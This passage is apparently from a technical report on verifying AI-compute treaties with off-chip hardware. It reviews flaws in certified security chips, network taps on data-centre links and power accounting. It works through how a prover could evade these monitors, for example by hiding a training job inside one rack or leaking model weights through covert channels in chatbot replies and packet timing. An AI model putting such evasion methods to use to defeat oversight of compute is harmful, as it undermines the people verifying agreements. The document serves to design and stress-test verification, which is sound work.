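In *TPM-FAIL*, Moghimi, Sunar and colleagues (2019) timed several TPMs and found two that signed faster when the secret number used for a signature began with zeros. One was an STMicroelectronics chip certified to EAL4+ and FIPS 140-2 level 2. The other was Intel's TPM, firmware that runs on a small processor in Intel chipsets and was used in many Lenovo, Dell and HP computers. The team recovered a key from the STMicroelectronics chip after collecting about 40,000 signatures in 80 minutes. For Intel's TPM, it needed about 1,250 signatures and four minutes. The team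 also extracted a key from Intel's TPM over a local network in about five hours.

The STMicroelectronics chip received its Common Criteria certificate in 2018, even though the requirements for TPMs explicitly include resistance to timing attacks. The researchers reported its timing flaw in May 2019. Intel's TPM contained an outdated version of Intel's own cryptographic library.

Minerva, another group of timing flaws published in 2019, affected the Athena IDProtect smart card, which also had both kinds of certificate. The card used a separately certified Atmel library that offered a secure set of elliptic-curve functions and a fast set with less protection. According to Janovsky and colleagues, the card's developers probably called the fast ones by mistake. The library worked as documented, and the flaw arose when another company built it into a product.

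EUCLEAK, which Roche published in September 2024, lasted much longer. Infineon's signing code has to calculate the inverse of the secret number, a step similar to division whose duration depends on its input. The code hides the secret number by first multiplying it by a random mask, but the mask was too short. An attacker with a few minutes of physical access and about €10,000 of equipment could measure the chip's electromagnetic signals and recover the key.

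Roche estimated that the flaw had existed for at least 14 years and had passed through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations, all at level 4 or 5 for vulnerability testing. It affected every YubiKey 5 with firmware older than version 5.7 and, as far as Roche knew, every Infineon security chip that ran the library. Those chips span four generations, from 90 to 28 nanometres, so a coarser process node gave no protection. Infineon had a working patch by July 2024, but owners cannot update a YubiKey's firmware. heise online's *EUCLEAK* reports that some products had to be recertified with new software, and that Germany's security agency cleared the national identity card. *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025) describes a project at the security company NCC Group to reproduce the attack.

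Roche advises people to keep using affected security keys because a thief must first get hold of the device. This is sound advice for someone worried about stolen passwords, but it doesn't help a treaty verifier, because a network tap sits in the prover's building, where the prover may have months to measure it. If the prover extracted the tap's signing key, it could sign false fingerprints without altering the silicon, and an inspector who compared the chip with its layout would find nothing wrong.

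### Errors in code that anyone could read

The Trusted Computing Group, the industry body behind the TPM standard, publishes reference code that many manufacturers use in their products. In early 2023 it corrected two errors that Francisco Falcon of the security company Quarkslab had found in the routine that decrypts parts of a command. A malformed command could make the TPM read or write two bytes past the end of the memory set aside for the command. The write could crash the TPM and might let an attacker run code inside it.

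The affected code dates back to a version published in 2014, so it had been open to inspection for more than eight years. Hardware and software TPMs based on it could inherit the errors, though the number affected depends on how closely each manufacturer copied the code. In 2025 the group corrected another out-of-bounds read, in a signing routine.

### A built-in key in contactless cards

MIFARE Classic is a contactless card from the 1990s that many buildings and transport systems still use, although researchers had thoroughly broken it by 2009. Shanghai Fudan Microelectronics makes compatible cards without a licence, and in 2020 it released one meant to resist the known attacks. Teuwen (2024), in *MIFARE Classic*, reported several backdoors in cards of this family. According to his employer, Quarkslab, the 2020 card had a hardware backdoor, a secret key that worked whatever keys the owner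 had set. Security Affairs reports that older cards had another backdoor key, which several manufacturers shared.

A universal key is unlikely to be an accident, although its designers may have intended it for factory testing. It went unnoticed for about four years in a card that anyone could buy. Because this was a cheap access card and not a high-assurance chip, the case is weak evidence about certification. It does show that a manufacturer can ship a working backdoor in a very small chip, and that outsiders can find one by experiment without photographing the silicon.

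### How often certified products turn out to be flawed

The sec-certs project by Janovsky and colleagues used software to collect the documents for 5,356 active and archived Common Criteria certificates and match the certified products to the US government's database of known vulnerabilities. The software linked 362 of the certificates, or about 7%, to at least one vulnerability. When the researchers checked a sample by hand, 89% of the matches were correct.

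About 59% of these vulnerabilities became public after the product was certified. The other 41% were already public, although some of those products may have included a fix. One maker took three years after certification to fix three vulnerabilities that had been public before it. The most common weaknesses, such as writing past the end of a memory buffer, were similar to those in open-source software.

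Higher assurance levels were associated with slightly less severe vulnerabilities on average (correlation −0.28), but not with fewer of them (correlation −0.02, too weak to distinguish from chance). The evaluations may not have caused the lower severity, since makers who seek a high level may also be more careful.

These two figures leave out smart cards because the smart card industry rarely reports flaws to the database. The project could link only two flaws to certified smart cards. ROCA was linked to 16 certificates, and a leak in NXP chips was linked to seven. Roche and a colleague demonstrated the leak in 2021 by measuring the electromagnetic signals of Google's Titan security key for about ten hours. The known cases show what kinds of flaws occur in small certified chips and how long they can last, but with so little reporting, nobody outside the industry can say how common they are.

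### Why the flaws lasted for years

Arithmetic with variable timing is the most common cause of vulnerabilities in the certified chips. It caused TPM-Fail, Minerva and EUCLEAK. All three errors were in the routines that handle signing keys, and these routines are a small part of each chip's code. A smaller chip has fewer routines, but it still needs these if it signs its own records.

Testing only for known attacks partly explains EUCLEAK. Some experts had considered the inversion method safe, and Roche knew of no earlier attack of this kind on it. This limit on testing does not explain TPM-Fail, because the chip's evaluators were supposed to test for timing leaks.

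Repeating an evaluation helped surprisingly little. If each of the 80 evaluations had had an independent 5% chance of finding EUCLEAK, the chance that all of them missed it would have been

0.95^80 ≈ 1.7%

Either each evaluation had a very small chance of finding the flaw, or the evaluations were far from independent. The second seems likely, because evaluations of related chips tend to reuse the same methods and rely on earlier results. Two governments that use the same tools and tests on a module could likewise miss the same flaws.

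A single flaw in a closed library can affect many products. The sec-certs software found 119 other certificates that refer to the 16 directly affected by ROCA, though some of the products they cover may not have used the faulty code. Infineon's signing library was in YubiKeys, in smart cards from other companies and in TPMs. Cankaya suggests putting taps from different makers on the same cable and comparing their results, but taps sold under different brands could still contain the same library. The two sides would need a list of every component in each device to know whether the makers were independent.

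New features also contributed, though the evidence for this is weaker. The older TPM 1.2 standard supported only RSA signatures. TPM 2.0 added elliptic curves, where the TPM-Fail leak occurred, and its long list of commands meant the reference code had more input to process and more places where memory errors could occur.

Secrecy delayed discovery most clearly in the Infineon cases. Common Criteria scores an attack partly by how hard it is to learn about the design, so a secret design can earn a better rating. Nemec and colleagues criticise this rule, arguing that secrecy delays the discovery of flaws and so makes their effects worse. Roche had to buy a programmable card with a similar chip, reconstruct Infineon's algorithm from its electromagnetic signals, and work on and off for two years. Accounts differ on how much the laboratories could see. Nemec and colleagues write that Infineon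 supplied the ROCA library for certification without its source code, whereas Roche says that laboratories get source code during evaluations. If Roche is right about the earlier evaluations as well, dozens of teams had access to the faulty line of code and did not recognise the flaw.

### What a minimal, open and verified design would have changed

Leaving out functions, publishing the code and proving the design correct would each have stopped different flaws.

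| Flaw | Fewer functions | Published code | Proof that covers timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROCA | Yes, if the chip does not generate its own keys | Probably, because the formula is easy to see | Only if the specification requires random primes |
| TPM-Fail, Minerva, EUCLEAK | No, if the chip still has to sign | Likely sooner discovery | Yes |
| Titan security key | No, if the chip still has to sign | Little help | No, because the leak was electromagnetic |
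| TPM 2.0 reference code | Perhaps, with fewer commands | No, the code was public | Yes, if it covers memory use |
| Fudan card | Yes, if the extra key is removed | Yes, if the chip matches the design | Yes, if the chip matches the design |

ROCA shows most clearly how much a proof depends on its specification. Infineon's formula always produced primes of the right length, so a proof that the chip outputs two such primes would have succeeded despite the flaw. Parfait's signer avoids this problem because its owner loads the keys from outside. Nemec and colleagues likewise recommend generating keys elsewhere and importing them. They also suggest having two or more independent implementations create a key together, so that one weak generator cannot compromise it.

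Proofs that cover timing, such as Knox's and Parfait's, would help most against the timing flaws. They would have exposed the variable-time inversion behind EUCLEAK, even though Roche measured it through electromagnetic signals, because the chip took a different number of clock cycles for different secrets. They would have missed the leak in the Titan key, where the electromagnetic signals depended on the data being processed. Designers still need shielding, random masking and laboratory measurements against leaks of that kind, and a state that owns the building housing the chip will have better measuring equipment than Roche did.

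### Would an open module do better?

Supporters of an open module can fairly reply that these were closed commercial products designed to be cheap and fast. A module for a treaty can be slower. Infineon's shortcut for generating primes was probably meant to save time, whereas Parfait's signer gives up speed for a proof of its timing. Infineon's formula would also have been much easier to spot in published code, since one line shows how little randomness each prime contains. Small chips still look more secure than the large processors whose confidential computing researchers have repeatedly broken.

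This reply is persuasive about secrecy but less so about openness alone. The errors in the TPM reference code remained for more than eight years after it was published, and ordinary Ibex still had a bug after extensive testing. Publishing code lets people look for flaws, but someone still has to do the searching. Under a treaty, both governments would have strong reasons to pay for that work, which few TPM users have had. The case is therefore stronger for code that is both open and verified. No chip of that kind has yet faced years of public attack comparable to those on Infineon's chips, so its supporters have to argue from its design rather than its record.

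Most of the flaws in the certified chips were probably accidents that nobody was trying to hide, yet several lasted for five to 14 years. An attacker planting a similar flaw would choose one that looked like an ordinary mistake, and could claim it was one if somebody found it. A ROCA-style formula, for example, would have passed for an attempt to save time. This makes a planted flaw attractive to a covert adversary, though less so if both countries use the same design.

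An accidental flaw can help a cheat as much as a deliberate one if the cheat finds it first. The researchers in these cases reported what they found, but a prover that discovered a timing leak in a tap's signing code would have every reason to keep it secret. The two governments would do better to assume that each is searching for such flaws, and to agree in advance to replace keys and devices at regular intervals, even when nobody has reported a problem.

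Patel describes how owners of a certified product must choose between installing a security patch, which takes them outside the certified version, and keeping a version with a known flaw. For a treaty module, both sides would need to inspect each new version. Storing firmware in read-only memory protects a tap from tampering by the prover, but if the firmware has a flaw, the two sides must either stop using the faulty function or replace the chip. Updatable firmware is quicker to fix, but the update mechanism becomes part of the TCB, and both governments have to approve every change before it reaches a device.

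## What a separate module can see of an accelerator

A separate module records only what reaches it, even if two governments inspect it, prove its design correct and keep its firmware up to date. The prover owns the accelerators, chooses their software and produces most of the traffic on the cables. The main objection to separation is that the verifier has to work out what a chip is doing from signals that the chip's owner can shape. For example, a tap hashes a reply that contains a hidden message just as it hashes any other reply.

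Supporters of taps answer that secret work is of little use without inputs and outputs. Cankaya (2026), in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, argues that a verifier who could capture and check every bit crossing the edge of a data centre would need no other taps. Because nobody can check every bit perfectly, Cankaya also estimates the cost of taps deeper inside the building.

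### Where the sensors could go

Engineers call traffic between a data centre and the outside world north–south, and traffic among the machines inside it east–west. Accelerators sit in servers, servers in racks, and racks in pods, which are groups joined by fast links. Cankaya's example pod has 256 H100-generation GPUs and costs about $12 million, including its share of the building.

The costs below are Cankaya's estimates for materials alone, as a share of the whole data centre's cost. Guards and inspections would cost extra.

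| Place | What it shows | Data rate | Cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre edge | Prompts, replies, commands | About 600 gigabits a second for 200,000 GPUs | Under 0.01% | Work whose results stay inside or leave in disguise |
| Storage links | Models and data loaded, progress saved | About 3 terabits a second per pod | 0.3–0.5% | Extra use of a model already loaded |
| Links among accelerators in different servers or pods | Samples of the computation itself | About 205 terabits a second per pod | 0.2–1.5% | Work below the tapped level |
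| Copper inside a rack | Exchanges among neighbouring GPUs | About 130 terabytes a second in one 72-GPU rack | No estimate | Work within one GPU |
| Memory interface | Weights and intermediate results | Terabytes a second per chip | No estimate | Little, if the tap keeps up |
| Power and other analog readings | How hard the chips are working | Very low | No estimate | What the chips are computing |

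The edge is cheap to tap because a chatbot's replies are small. By Cankaya's calculation, the example pod produces 385,000 tokens a second, and the usual streaming format wraps each one in about 250 bytes:

385,000 × 250 × 8 ≈ 0.77 gigabits a second

Even with 100 times the expected traffic, a data centre of 200,000 GPUs would need about 150 FPGAs and 300 transceivers, costing $885,000 in total. Colossus 1, a data centre of that size owned by the AI company xAI, cost about $9.3 billion. The German stock exchange already uses dozens of FPGA devices to capture trading traffic in full.

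Storage taps record which models a pod loads, which data sets it reads and when it saves a checkpoint, a snapshot of a model partway through training. This traffic comes in bursts. DeepSeek's storage system peaks at around 40 gigabytes a second but averages about three, so several pods could share one set of tap processors. If the operator has installed fibre that is hard to split, new transceivers would add about $40,000 per pod.

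Links among accelerators carry the most informative traffic, including gradients, the corrections to a model's weights that its copies exchange during training. This traffic reaches 205 terabits a second, which is too much to store. Cankaya proposes putting a splitter on every link and using an optical switch to connect one link at a time, chosen at random, to a recorder. Sampling 0.01% of the traffic would produce about 20 gigabits a second, which a single FPGA could hash. A large gradient is practically unique, so a captured piece can show whether the declared job produced it. The system would cost about $25,000 per pod if the taps covered only the links between pods.

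Tapping links inside pods costs more, partly because splitters take light from the signal. Diverting 10% of the light weakens the main signal by about half a decibel, and measurements from Meta's data centres show that some links already run near their limits, so Cankaya expects more of them to fail. Many links inside pods use multimode fibre, which is cheaper but leaves too little light to divert. Replacing those transceivers would add about 1% to the data centre's cost. Google's pods are even harder to tap because they send light both ways through one fibre. They can hold more than 9,000 accelerators, so an entire frontier training run could fit inside one pod and never cross a tap between pods.

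### Copper and memory

Inside a rack, accelerators usually communicate over copper. A simple splitter can't tap a copper link, so the tap has to receive the signal, turn it back into bits and send it on. At 224 gigabits a second, a copper lane uses four voltage levels to carry two bits in each symbol, so each symbol lasts about nine trillionths of a second. The path can weaken the signal by up to 45 decibels, to about 1/30,000 of its original power. Recovering the bits takes a fast signal processor, and inspectors would want to keep chips that complex out of the TCB.

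Cankaya describes two ways around this, both of which need a manufacturer's help. The maker of the rack's switch chips could add an output that copies some of the decoded traffic without delaying the original. Or the maker of retimers, chips that clean up a signal partway along a cable, could add a similar output. Current retimers delay the signal by about 60 billionths of a second at each hop, and the delay would probably be longer at 224 gigabits per second. Cankaya expects either option to take at least a year to reach manufacturing.

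A tap on the memory interface would reveal more than a tap on any cable, because a model's weights and intermediate results pass through that interface. Baker and colleagues consider such a tap very difficult, since manufacturers put the memory in the same package as the accelerator. The tap would have to replace or modify that package, and its log would grow by one terabyte every second. Cankaya and colleagues mention Petrie's proposal to build a small chip into the memory to monitor this traffic. States could not add such a chip to accelerators they already have.

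### Power meters and other analog sensors

A power meter needs no access to the data at all. The verifier would use it for compute accounting, which means checking that declared jobs explain nearly all of the work the chips did. Baker and colleagues describe three ways to do this. The simplest is to count the hours that the chips were active and compare them with

declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × utilisation)

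Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a job achieves. It can be below 1% or around 90%, depending on the job and the skill of the engineers. About 50% is common in AI training.

Suppose a cluster runs for a million chip-hours. The prover declares a training job that would take all of them at 50% utilisation, but its engineers have secretly reached 60%. The job takes about 833,000 chip-hours, leaving about 167,000, or 17%, for hidden work. The verifier could assume 60% utilisation, but an honest prover at 50% could then explain only 83% of its chip-hours and would appear to be hiding work. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could help the prover reach the expected efficiency.

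The verifier could instead estimate the number of operations from the power draw, but the energy used per operation varies with the type of job, clock speed and cooling. While training Llama 3, Meta saw the cluster's speed change by 1–2% with the time of day.

The remaining option is to compare the detailed pattern of power use with the pattern expected from the declared job. But a prover might run the job in fewer chip-hours while imitating that pattern. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also expect that classifying jobs from power use will be hard when a state tries to deceive the verifier, though temporary access to the code would help.

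Measuring power for smaller groups of hardware reduces the error but needs more equipment. A few electricity meters can cover a whole data centre, while measuring each accelerator might mean putting an extra part between every chip and its power supply.

### A hidden job on a tapped pod

In one example, a pod has eight racks with 72 GPUs each. The prover declares that all eight racks serve an approved chatbot, but one is secretly training a model with 70 billion parameters. The verifier has taps at the data-centre edge, on the storage links and on the optical links between racks, and a power meter on each rack.

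Orders for the job enter through the edge, where the prover can hide them in prompts or uploaded images. These inputs are free-form, so re-running the chatbot would not show that a prompt was unusual. The edge tap hashes the orders, but the verifier learns nothing from them.

If the rack loaded an undeclared model or data set from storage, the hash would match nothing that the prover had declared, and the verifier could demand the data. The prover could avoid this by starting training from random weights, or from the approved chatbot already in memory, and having the chatbot write the training text. The rack could also keep its checkpoints in its roughly 13.5 terabytes of fast memory instead of saving them to storage.

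Sampling would expose a job spread over two racks. At two bytes per parameter, each training step would exchange about 140 gigabytes of gradients, and a 0.01% sample would capture about 14 megabytes of that on average. Sampling would miss the gradients of a job inside one rack, because they travel only over copper, which has no tap.

The trained weights then have to leave. At one byte per parameter they come to 5.6 × 10^11 bits. The other seven racks can hide data in the chatbot's replies, at the 0.1 bits per token that Cankaya and colleagues estimate when re-runs tolerate small differences. With 504 GPUs producing 2,000 tokens a second each, the transfer takes

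5.6 × 10^11 ÷ (504 × 2,000 × 0.1) ≈ 5.6 million seconds, or 64 days

If the job's product is a ten-kilobyte document instead of a model, the same channel carries it out in under a second.

The power meters provide the only other evidence. Eight racks draw full power, but the declared replies account for the work of seven. The verifier could infer that 12.5% of the pod's capacity had no declared output, but the prover could blame the gap on an inefficient chatbot. In the accounting example, an error in the assumed utilisation hid 17%, so the verifier could not be sure that anything was wrong.

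The verifier could conclude from these readings that the pod had loaded no undeclared model and had not trained one across several racks, but it could not rule out the job that was actually running.

### Encrypted links

A tap on an encrypted link records only scrambled data. Cankaya thinks this is manageable for most current hardware, because the data centre's own servers usually hold the keys. The prover can store the keys and give them to the verification cluster after the session ends. If the prover chose the keys freely, it could hide a message in them, so Cankaya and colleagues suggest generating them with the same joint coin flip that sets the random numbers in packet headers.

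Confidential computing is harder to deal with, because the prover would have no keys to share. Google's, Amazon's and AMD's accelerators did not encrypt the links between chips when Cankaya wrote, but Nvidia plans to encrypt more of its links. States could require traffic on tapped links to be unencrypted, or use an active tap that decrypts the traffic and encrypts it again, which would add delay and make the device more complex. Baker and colleagues suggest leaving confidential computing off in normal operation and testing it occasionally on a small part of the hardware. A state that relied on confidential computing for verification inside the chip would make its taps less useful.

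### Messages in permitted traffic

The Secure Gateway Device removes messages from packet headers by rewriting them, but a prover can also use the number and order of packets. In Cankaya and colleagues' example, the gateway holds traffic for 10 milliseconds at a time on a link of 100 gigabits a second. Up to 625,000 small packets fit in that window. The prover can choose how many to send, which conveys up to

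log₂(625,000) ≈ 19 bits

per window, or about 1,900 bits a second. Varying the order of packets from many different connections could carry much more. The remedy is to fix the number of packets that each connection sends in a window, and the order of the connections.

Other messages could be hidden in readings that nobody can recompute, such as a GPU's temperature or a timestamp in nanoseconds. Cankaya would limit how often such readings leave the building and require them to follow a rigid format. With these limits, Cankaya guesses that a data centre of 100,000 GPUs could leak only about 100 bits a second, and calls this rate the most important unknown in judging whether edge taps are enough. At that rate, the 70-billion-parameter model would take about 177 years to leak.

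The guess depends on the verifier being able to re-run the work and predict the replies. If each visible token carries 0.1 hidden bits and each secret token takes 16 bits, the prover can send one secret token for every 160 that customers receive, or about 0.6% of the output. A data centre producing 100 million tokens a second could therefore send 625,000 secret tokens a second.

None of these measures stops messages from going in. Cankaya explains in *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III* that rewriting a customer's prompt without changing its meaning or harming the service is much harder than rewriting a header.

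### Leaks around the tap

Servers also give off radio waves, sound and heat, and changes in their power use travel along the electricity supply. Cankaya judged that basic defences make these leaks negligible, citing laboratory attacks that sent about 1,000 bits a second by radio over three metres. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), a survey published a month later by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), cites much faster examples. One experiment sent 100,000 bits a second through a 15-centimetre concrete wall using only the radio emissions of ordinary memory chips. Another sent 17 million bits a second through six centimetres of steel with ultrasound, using purpose-built transmitters that a state might hide in a server.

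The defence relies on a limit from information theory. A channel of bandwidth *B* can carry at most

*C* = *B* × log₂(1 + *S*/*N*)

bits a second, where *S* is the strength of the signal and *N* that of the noise. To hold a radio band one gigahertz wide to 1,000 bits a second, the noise has to be about 1.4 million times as strong as the signal. The verifier can weaken the signal with a metal enclosure and raise the noise with a jammer. Since the verifier knows the jamming signal, its own sensors can subtract it and listen for a hidden transmitter.

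MIRI's example design puts eight racks in each enclosure. Filters clean the power cables, air gaps stop vibration from passing between racks, and the cooling water falls through open air so that sound cannot travel along it. A plate of tempered glass under each rack would shatter if anyone drilled up from a tunnel. The materials would cost roughly $35,000 to $150,000, or 0.1–0.5% of the price of the racks, and guards and inspections would cost extra. Taking ten racks apart could destroy tens of millions of dollars of hardware each time.

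The design comes from a three-week literature review, and MIRI recommends building a prototype and having experts attack it. The design aims to limit leaks to a few thousand bits a second. At 5,000 bits a second, leaking the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model would take more than three years. But the same rate could also carry about 300 tokens a second at 16 bits each, or 27 million tokens a day. That is enough text to matter if the agreement forbids covert influence campaigns, so the acceptable leak rate depends on what the states have banned.

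### Memory challenges

To detect a stored secret model like the one on the rack in the worked example, Baker and colleagues suggest that a device on the network could upload enough data to fill most of a cluster's memory, then check that the cluster can return it. If the data is random, the cluster cannot compress it, so a chip that was also storing a secret model would run out of room. Cankaya lists a similar technique, memory pinging, as an optional addition to taps. Memory wipes go further by periodically erasing everything in memory, which would destroy the progress of a hidden training run.

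The check has to cover nearly all of the memory. A 70-gigabyte model takes up about 0.5% of the rack's 13.5 terabytes, and the prover could also move it to a solid-state drive during the check. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* estimates that a wipe would have to erase more than 99.99% of a rack's memory to remove checkpoints reliably, and rates this as possibly impractical within a year. It rates proof of memory, in which the chips show what they are storing, as "probably practical". In an initial test, the hardware company Amodo Design reportedly needed about 24 hours to wipe one rack and left more than 100 terabytes unwiped. Keeping drives outside the racks would leave less storage to wipe.

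### Limiting the bandwidth between pods

A simpler approach is to make large hidden training runs too slow to be worthwhile. Scher and Thiergart propose dividing accelerators into groups of, for example, 128 chips. Links inside a group would stay fast, but links to the outside would carry only enough data for text prompts and replies. The verifier would not need to read the traffic.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, a project supervised by MIRI's Aaron Scher, explain why this could separate training from inference, the everyday running of a finished model. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters. In training, each copy of such a model would send and receive about 1.3 terabytes of gradients at every step, or roughly 270 gigabytes a second if a step takes ten seconds. For inference, a rack of 72 GPUs producing 10,000 tokens a second each,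 at two bytes per token, needs

72 × 10,000 × 2 ≈ 1.4 megabytes a second

They tested the idea on two servers with two Nvidia A100 GPUs each. Software on the servers recorded the traffic between them while they ran different jobs:

| Job | Traffic between the servers |
|---|---|
| Training an 8-billion-parameter model and a smaller one | 2–3 gigabytes a second |
| Answering text prompts | About 10 kilobytes a second |
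| Generating images | Peaks of about 700 kilobytes a second |
| Training with infrequent updates | Bursts of 150–200 megabytes a second |

The last row shows an attempt to evade the limit using DiLoCo, in which each server trains alone and the servers combine their results only occasionally, here every 500 steps. DiLoCo cut total traffic from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but the bursts still set off an alarm at one megabyte a second. Loading a model at the start of an honest job also broke the limit, so the rules would need an exception for that.

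A hard limit of one megabyte a second would have slowed the DiLoCo run but not prevented it. Sending 100 gigabytes at that speed takes about 28 hours, which is slow for a small experiment, and methods that communicate less would be faster. Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test reinforcement learning, which consists mostly of inference, or methods that train only a small part of a model. Their monitor took one reading every 15 seconds and ran on the machines it was monitoring, where they say a prover could easily fake the results.

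Amodo's 2026 prototype moves the control into hardware. Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that the company limited the bandwidth of individual trays within a rack using data processing units, which are programmable network cards, and also built prototype taps. A data processing unit is a complex commercial chip, so rival states would still have to decide whether to trust it. According to *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, limiters could hold traffic to 100 kilobits a second with a year's preparation. That is about a hundredth of what the 72-GPU rack above would need for text at full speed.

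Limits on bandwidth between pods do not restrict training within a pod, so pod size matters most. Lucid Computing's design brief *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* combines small pods with throttled links. Its stated aim is to make it uneconomic to train models at least ten times the size of current frontier models, and it presents the design as a first step towards taps with re-computation.

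### How large a violation could stay hidden

Baker and colleagues conclude that off-chip verification suits agreements that can accept "significant error bars", where a small undeclared share of computing is not a major concern. They expect such a share to be tolerable mainly in an agreement's early years, because the computing power needed for a given capability falls over time while the total supply grows. It could remain tolerable for longer if societies become better at withstanding misuse.

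A small share of a large data centre can be a lot of computing. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 54-day stretch of Llama 3 training on 16,384 H100s, or about 21 million GPU-hours. A data centre with 100,000 such GPUs provides 876 million GPU-hours a year. If the verifier can account for all but 1% of them, the prover could hide 8.8 million GPU-hours a year, about two-fifths of that training run. With 5% unaccounted for, the prover could hide about two such runs a year, and with 17%, about seven.

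These hidden hours are much less useful if the chips cannot work together. A group of 128 H100s provides about 1.1 million GPU-hours a year, so an isolated group would need about 19 years to match the Llama 3 run. Accounting limits the total computing a prover can hide, and bandwidth limits restrict how much of that total can go into a single model.

This protection weakens as racks become more powerful. Cankaya expects that one rack of Nvidia's planned NVL576 system could train what counted as a frontier model in April 2026. An agreement would need to cap a group's computing power instead of its number of chips. For racks like these, the cap might have to be lower than the computing power of a single rack, which would mean limiting or tapping the copper links inside the rack.

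## Checking an untrusted processor's results with a small trusted one

Tapping faster links inside a rack would make the module larger and harder to inspect. A small module could instead check the accelerator's answers without redoing all the work, because some answers are much easier to check than to compute.

### Freivalds' test

Most of the arithmetic in a language model is matrix multiplication. Multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices the ordinary way takes *n*³ multiplications. In the 1970s the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to check the result with only 3*n*² multiplications.

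Suppose an untrusted chip receives matrices *A* and *B* and returns a matrix *C* as their product. The checker picks a random column of numbers, *r*, and tests whether

*A* × (*B* × *r*) = *C* × *r*

Let the rows of *A* be (1, 2) and (3, 4), and those of *B* be (5, 6) and (7, 8). The rows of the true product are (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the chip returns a matrix *C* with 51 in place of 50. With *r* = (1, 1), *A*(*Br*) is (41, 93) and *Cr* is (41, 94), so the checker catches the error. With *r* = (1, 0), both are (19, 43), and the checker misses the error because *r* multiplies the column containing it by zero.

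If the checker picks only zeros and ones, a wrong matrix passes the check at most half the time, and 20 independent tries cut the chance to about one in a million. A larger range of random numbers catches more errors per try. If the checker does its arithmetic modulo a prime *p* larger than any possible entry, one try misses an error with a chance of at most 1/*p*, or about one in two billion for a 31-bit prime. For *n* = 4,096, the product takes 69 billion multiplications and the check takes 50 million, about 1,400 times fewer.

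The chip must not have access to *r* before it returns *C*, because if *r* were (1, 0), a chip with access to it could return any values in the second column without failing the check. The checker therefore needs a sound random-number generator, the type of circuit that Becker and colleagues attacked with a dopant trojan. The arithmetic also has to be exact, because rounding can make the two sides differ even when the chip works as designed.

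Moving the data is harder than checking it. With 8-bit inputs and 32-bit results, the three matrices in the 4,096 example take up about 100 megabytes. An H100 at full speed could finish the multiplication in about 70 microseconds, so a module that checked every product would have to receive about 1.5 terabytes a second. A module with a link of 16 gigabytes a second could check about 1% of the products, picked at random after the accelerator commits to its results.

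The check takes less computation when one matrix stays the same, as a model's weights do. For a weight matrix *W*, the checker picks a secret row *r* and calculates *s* = *r* × *W* once. Whenever the chip returns *y* as the product of *W* and an input *x*, the checker tests whether *r* × *y* = *s* × *x*, which takes 2*n* multiplications instead of *n*². *Maverick* (2026) describes a system in which a server computes a model's matrix–vector products and a client checks them using stored projections of the weights. For Llama 4, whose weights take about 400 gigabytes, the client stores 3.3 gigabytes, and the server does no work beyond the inference. But 3.3 gigabytes is still about 1,600 times the working memory of the Baochip-1x.

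### TrustGuard

*Architectural Support for Containment-based Security* (Zhang, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019) extended the principle beyond matrix multiplication to ordinary programs with a design called TrustGuard. A small chip, the Sentry, sits on the only path between an untrusted computer and the outside world. It releases an output only if signed, approved software produced it correctly.

Testing is unlikely to find every fault that matters. Zhang and colleagues cite an attack on RSA encryption that requires only that a processor multiply one pair of 64-bit numbers incorrectly. The Sentry would catch that error when it affected an output.

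The untrusted processor sends the Sentry a running record of its instructions' results. The Sentry repeats the arithmetic and compares its results with the record. Because the record contains each result, the Sentry can check several instructions at once, even when one depends on another. This lets it run at half the processor's clock speed. It also doesn't need the circuits that make fast processors complicated, such as those that predict a program's next step or reorder its instructions.

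The program's data stays in the computer's untrusted memory. The Sentry uses a secret key to compute a tag for each block of data, and arranges the tags in a tree. It stores the root internally, so it can detect altered or outdated data. A module might store *Maverick*'s projections the same way, but it would also have to encrypt them, because the accelerator must not be able to read them.

The Sentry prototype has 3,543 lines of hardware code, compared with 7,270 for Leon3, a simple processor, and 15,450 to 22,827 for three faster designs. Athalye and colleagues have since formally verified a device with 13,500 lines, so verifying the Sentry looks feasible.

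The slowdown figures come from a simulation of a single-core 2 GHz processor. With the Sentry at 1 GHz and a 16 GB/s link between them, the processor completed about 15% fewer instructions per clock cycle. Halving the link speed raised the loss to 28%, and a Sentry that checked only two instructions at a time raised it to 42%. The system used 41% more energy.

TrustGuard assumes that attackers cannot physically reach the Sentry or the gap it bridges. Under a treaty, the prover owns the building, so guards would have to prevent that access. The design also requires changes to the processor, which must send the record and store the tags. TrustGuard does not stop the untrusted computer from refusing to work.

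The main obstacle for AI is scale, because one Sentry serves one core and an accelerator has thousands of arithmetic units. Zhang and colleagues think that even an ordinary multicore processor would need infeasible bandwidth to have a Sentry for every core. They suggest that the Sentry could check only a short program that validates the result of a long one. Freivalds' test is a natural candidate for the short program. The accelerator would multiply the matrices, an ordinary processor would run the test, and the Sentry would check that processor.

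### A fast chip that proves its work to a slow one

*Verifiable ASICs* (Wahby, Howald and colleagues, 2016) describes Zebra, a system in which an untrusted ASIC (a chip built for one task) supplies a proof with its answer and a trusted ASIC checks the proof. The untrusted chip comes from an advanced factory, while the trusted one is made in an older factory that a government could control. The researchers modelled the untrusted chip on a 7-nanometre process and the trusted one on a 350-nanometre process.

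Zebra relies on the sumcheck protocol, which reduces a claim about a sum of 2^*n* terms to *n* short rounds (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026, *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*). In each round the checker sends a random challenge and the prover answers with a simple polynomial. A sum of a million terms takes about 20 rounds, and a false total almost certainly leads to a contradiction. A circuit can be written as layers of such sums, so the checker can work back from the output to the input one layer at a time.

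The arrangement is worthwhile only if

cost of proving on the fast chip + cost of checking on the slow chip < cost of running everything on the slow chip

The gap between the factories makes this possible. At typical supply voltages of 3.3 and 0.7 volts, each switch at 350 nanometres uses about

(350 ÷ 7) × (3.3 ÷ 0.7)² ≈ 1,100

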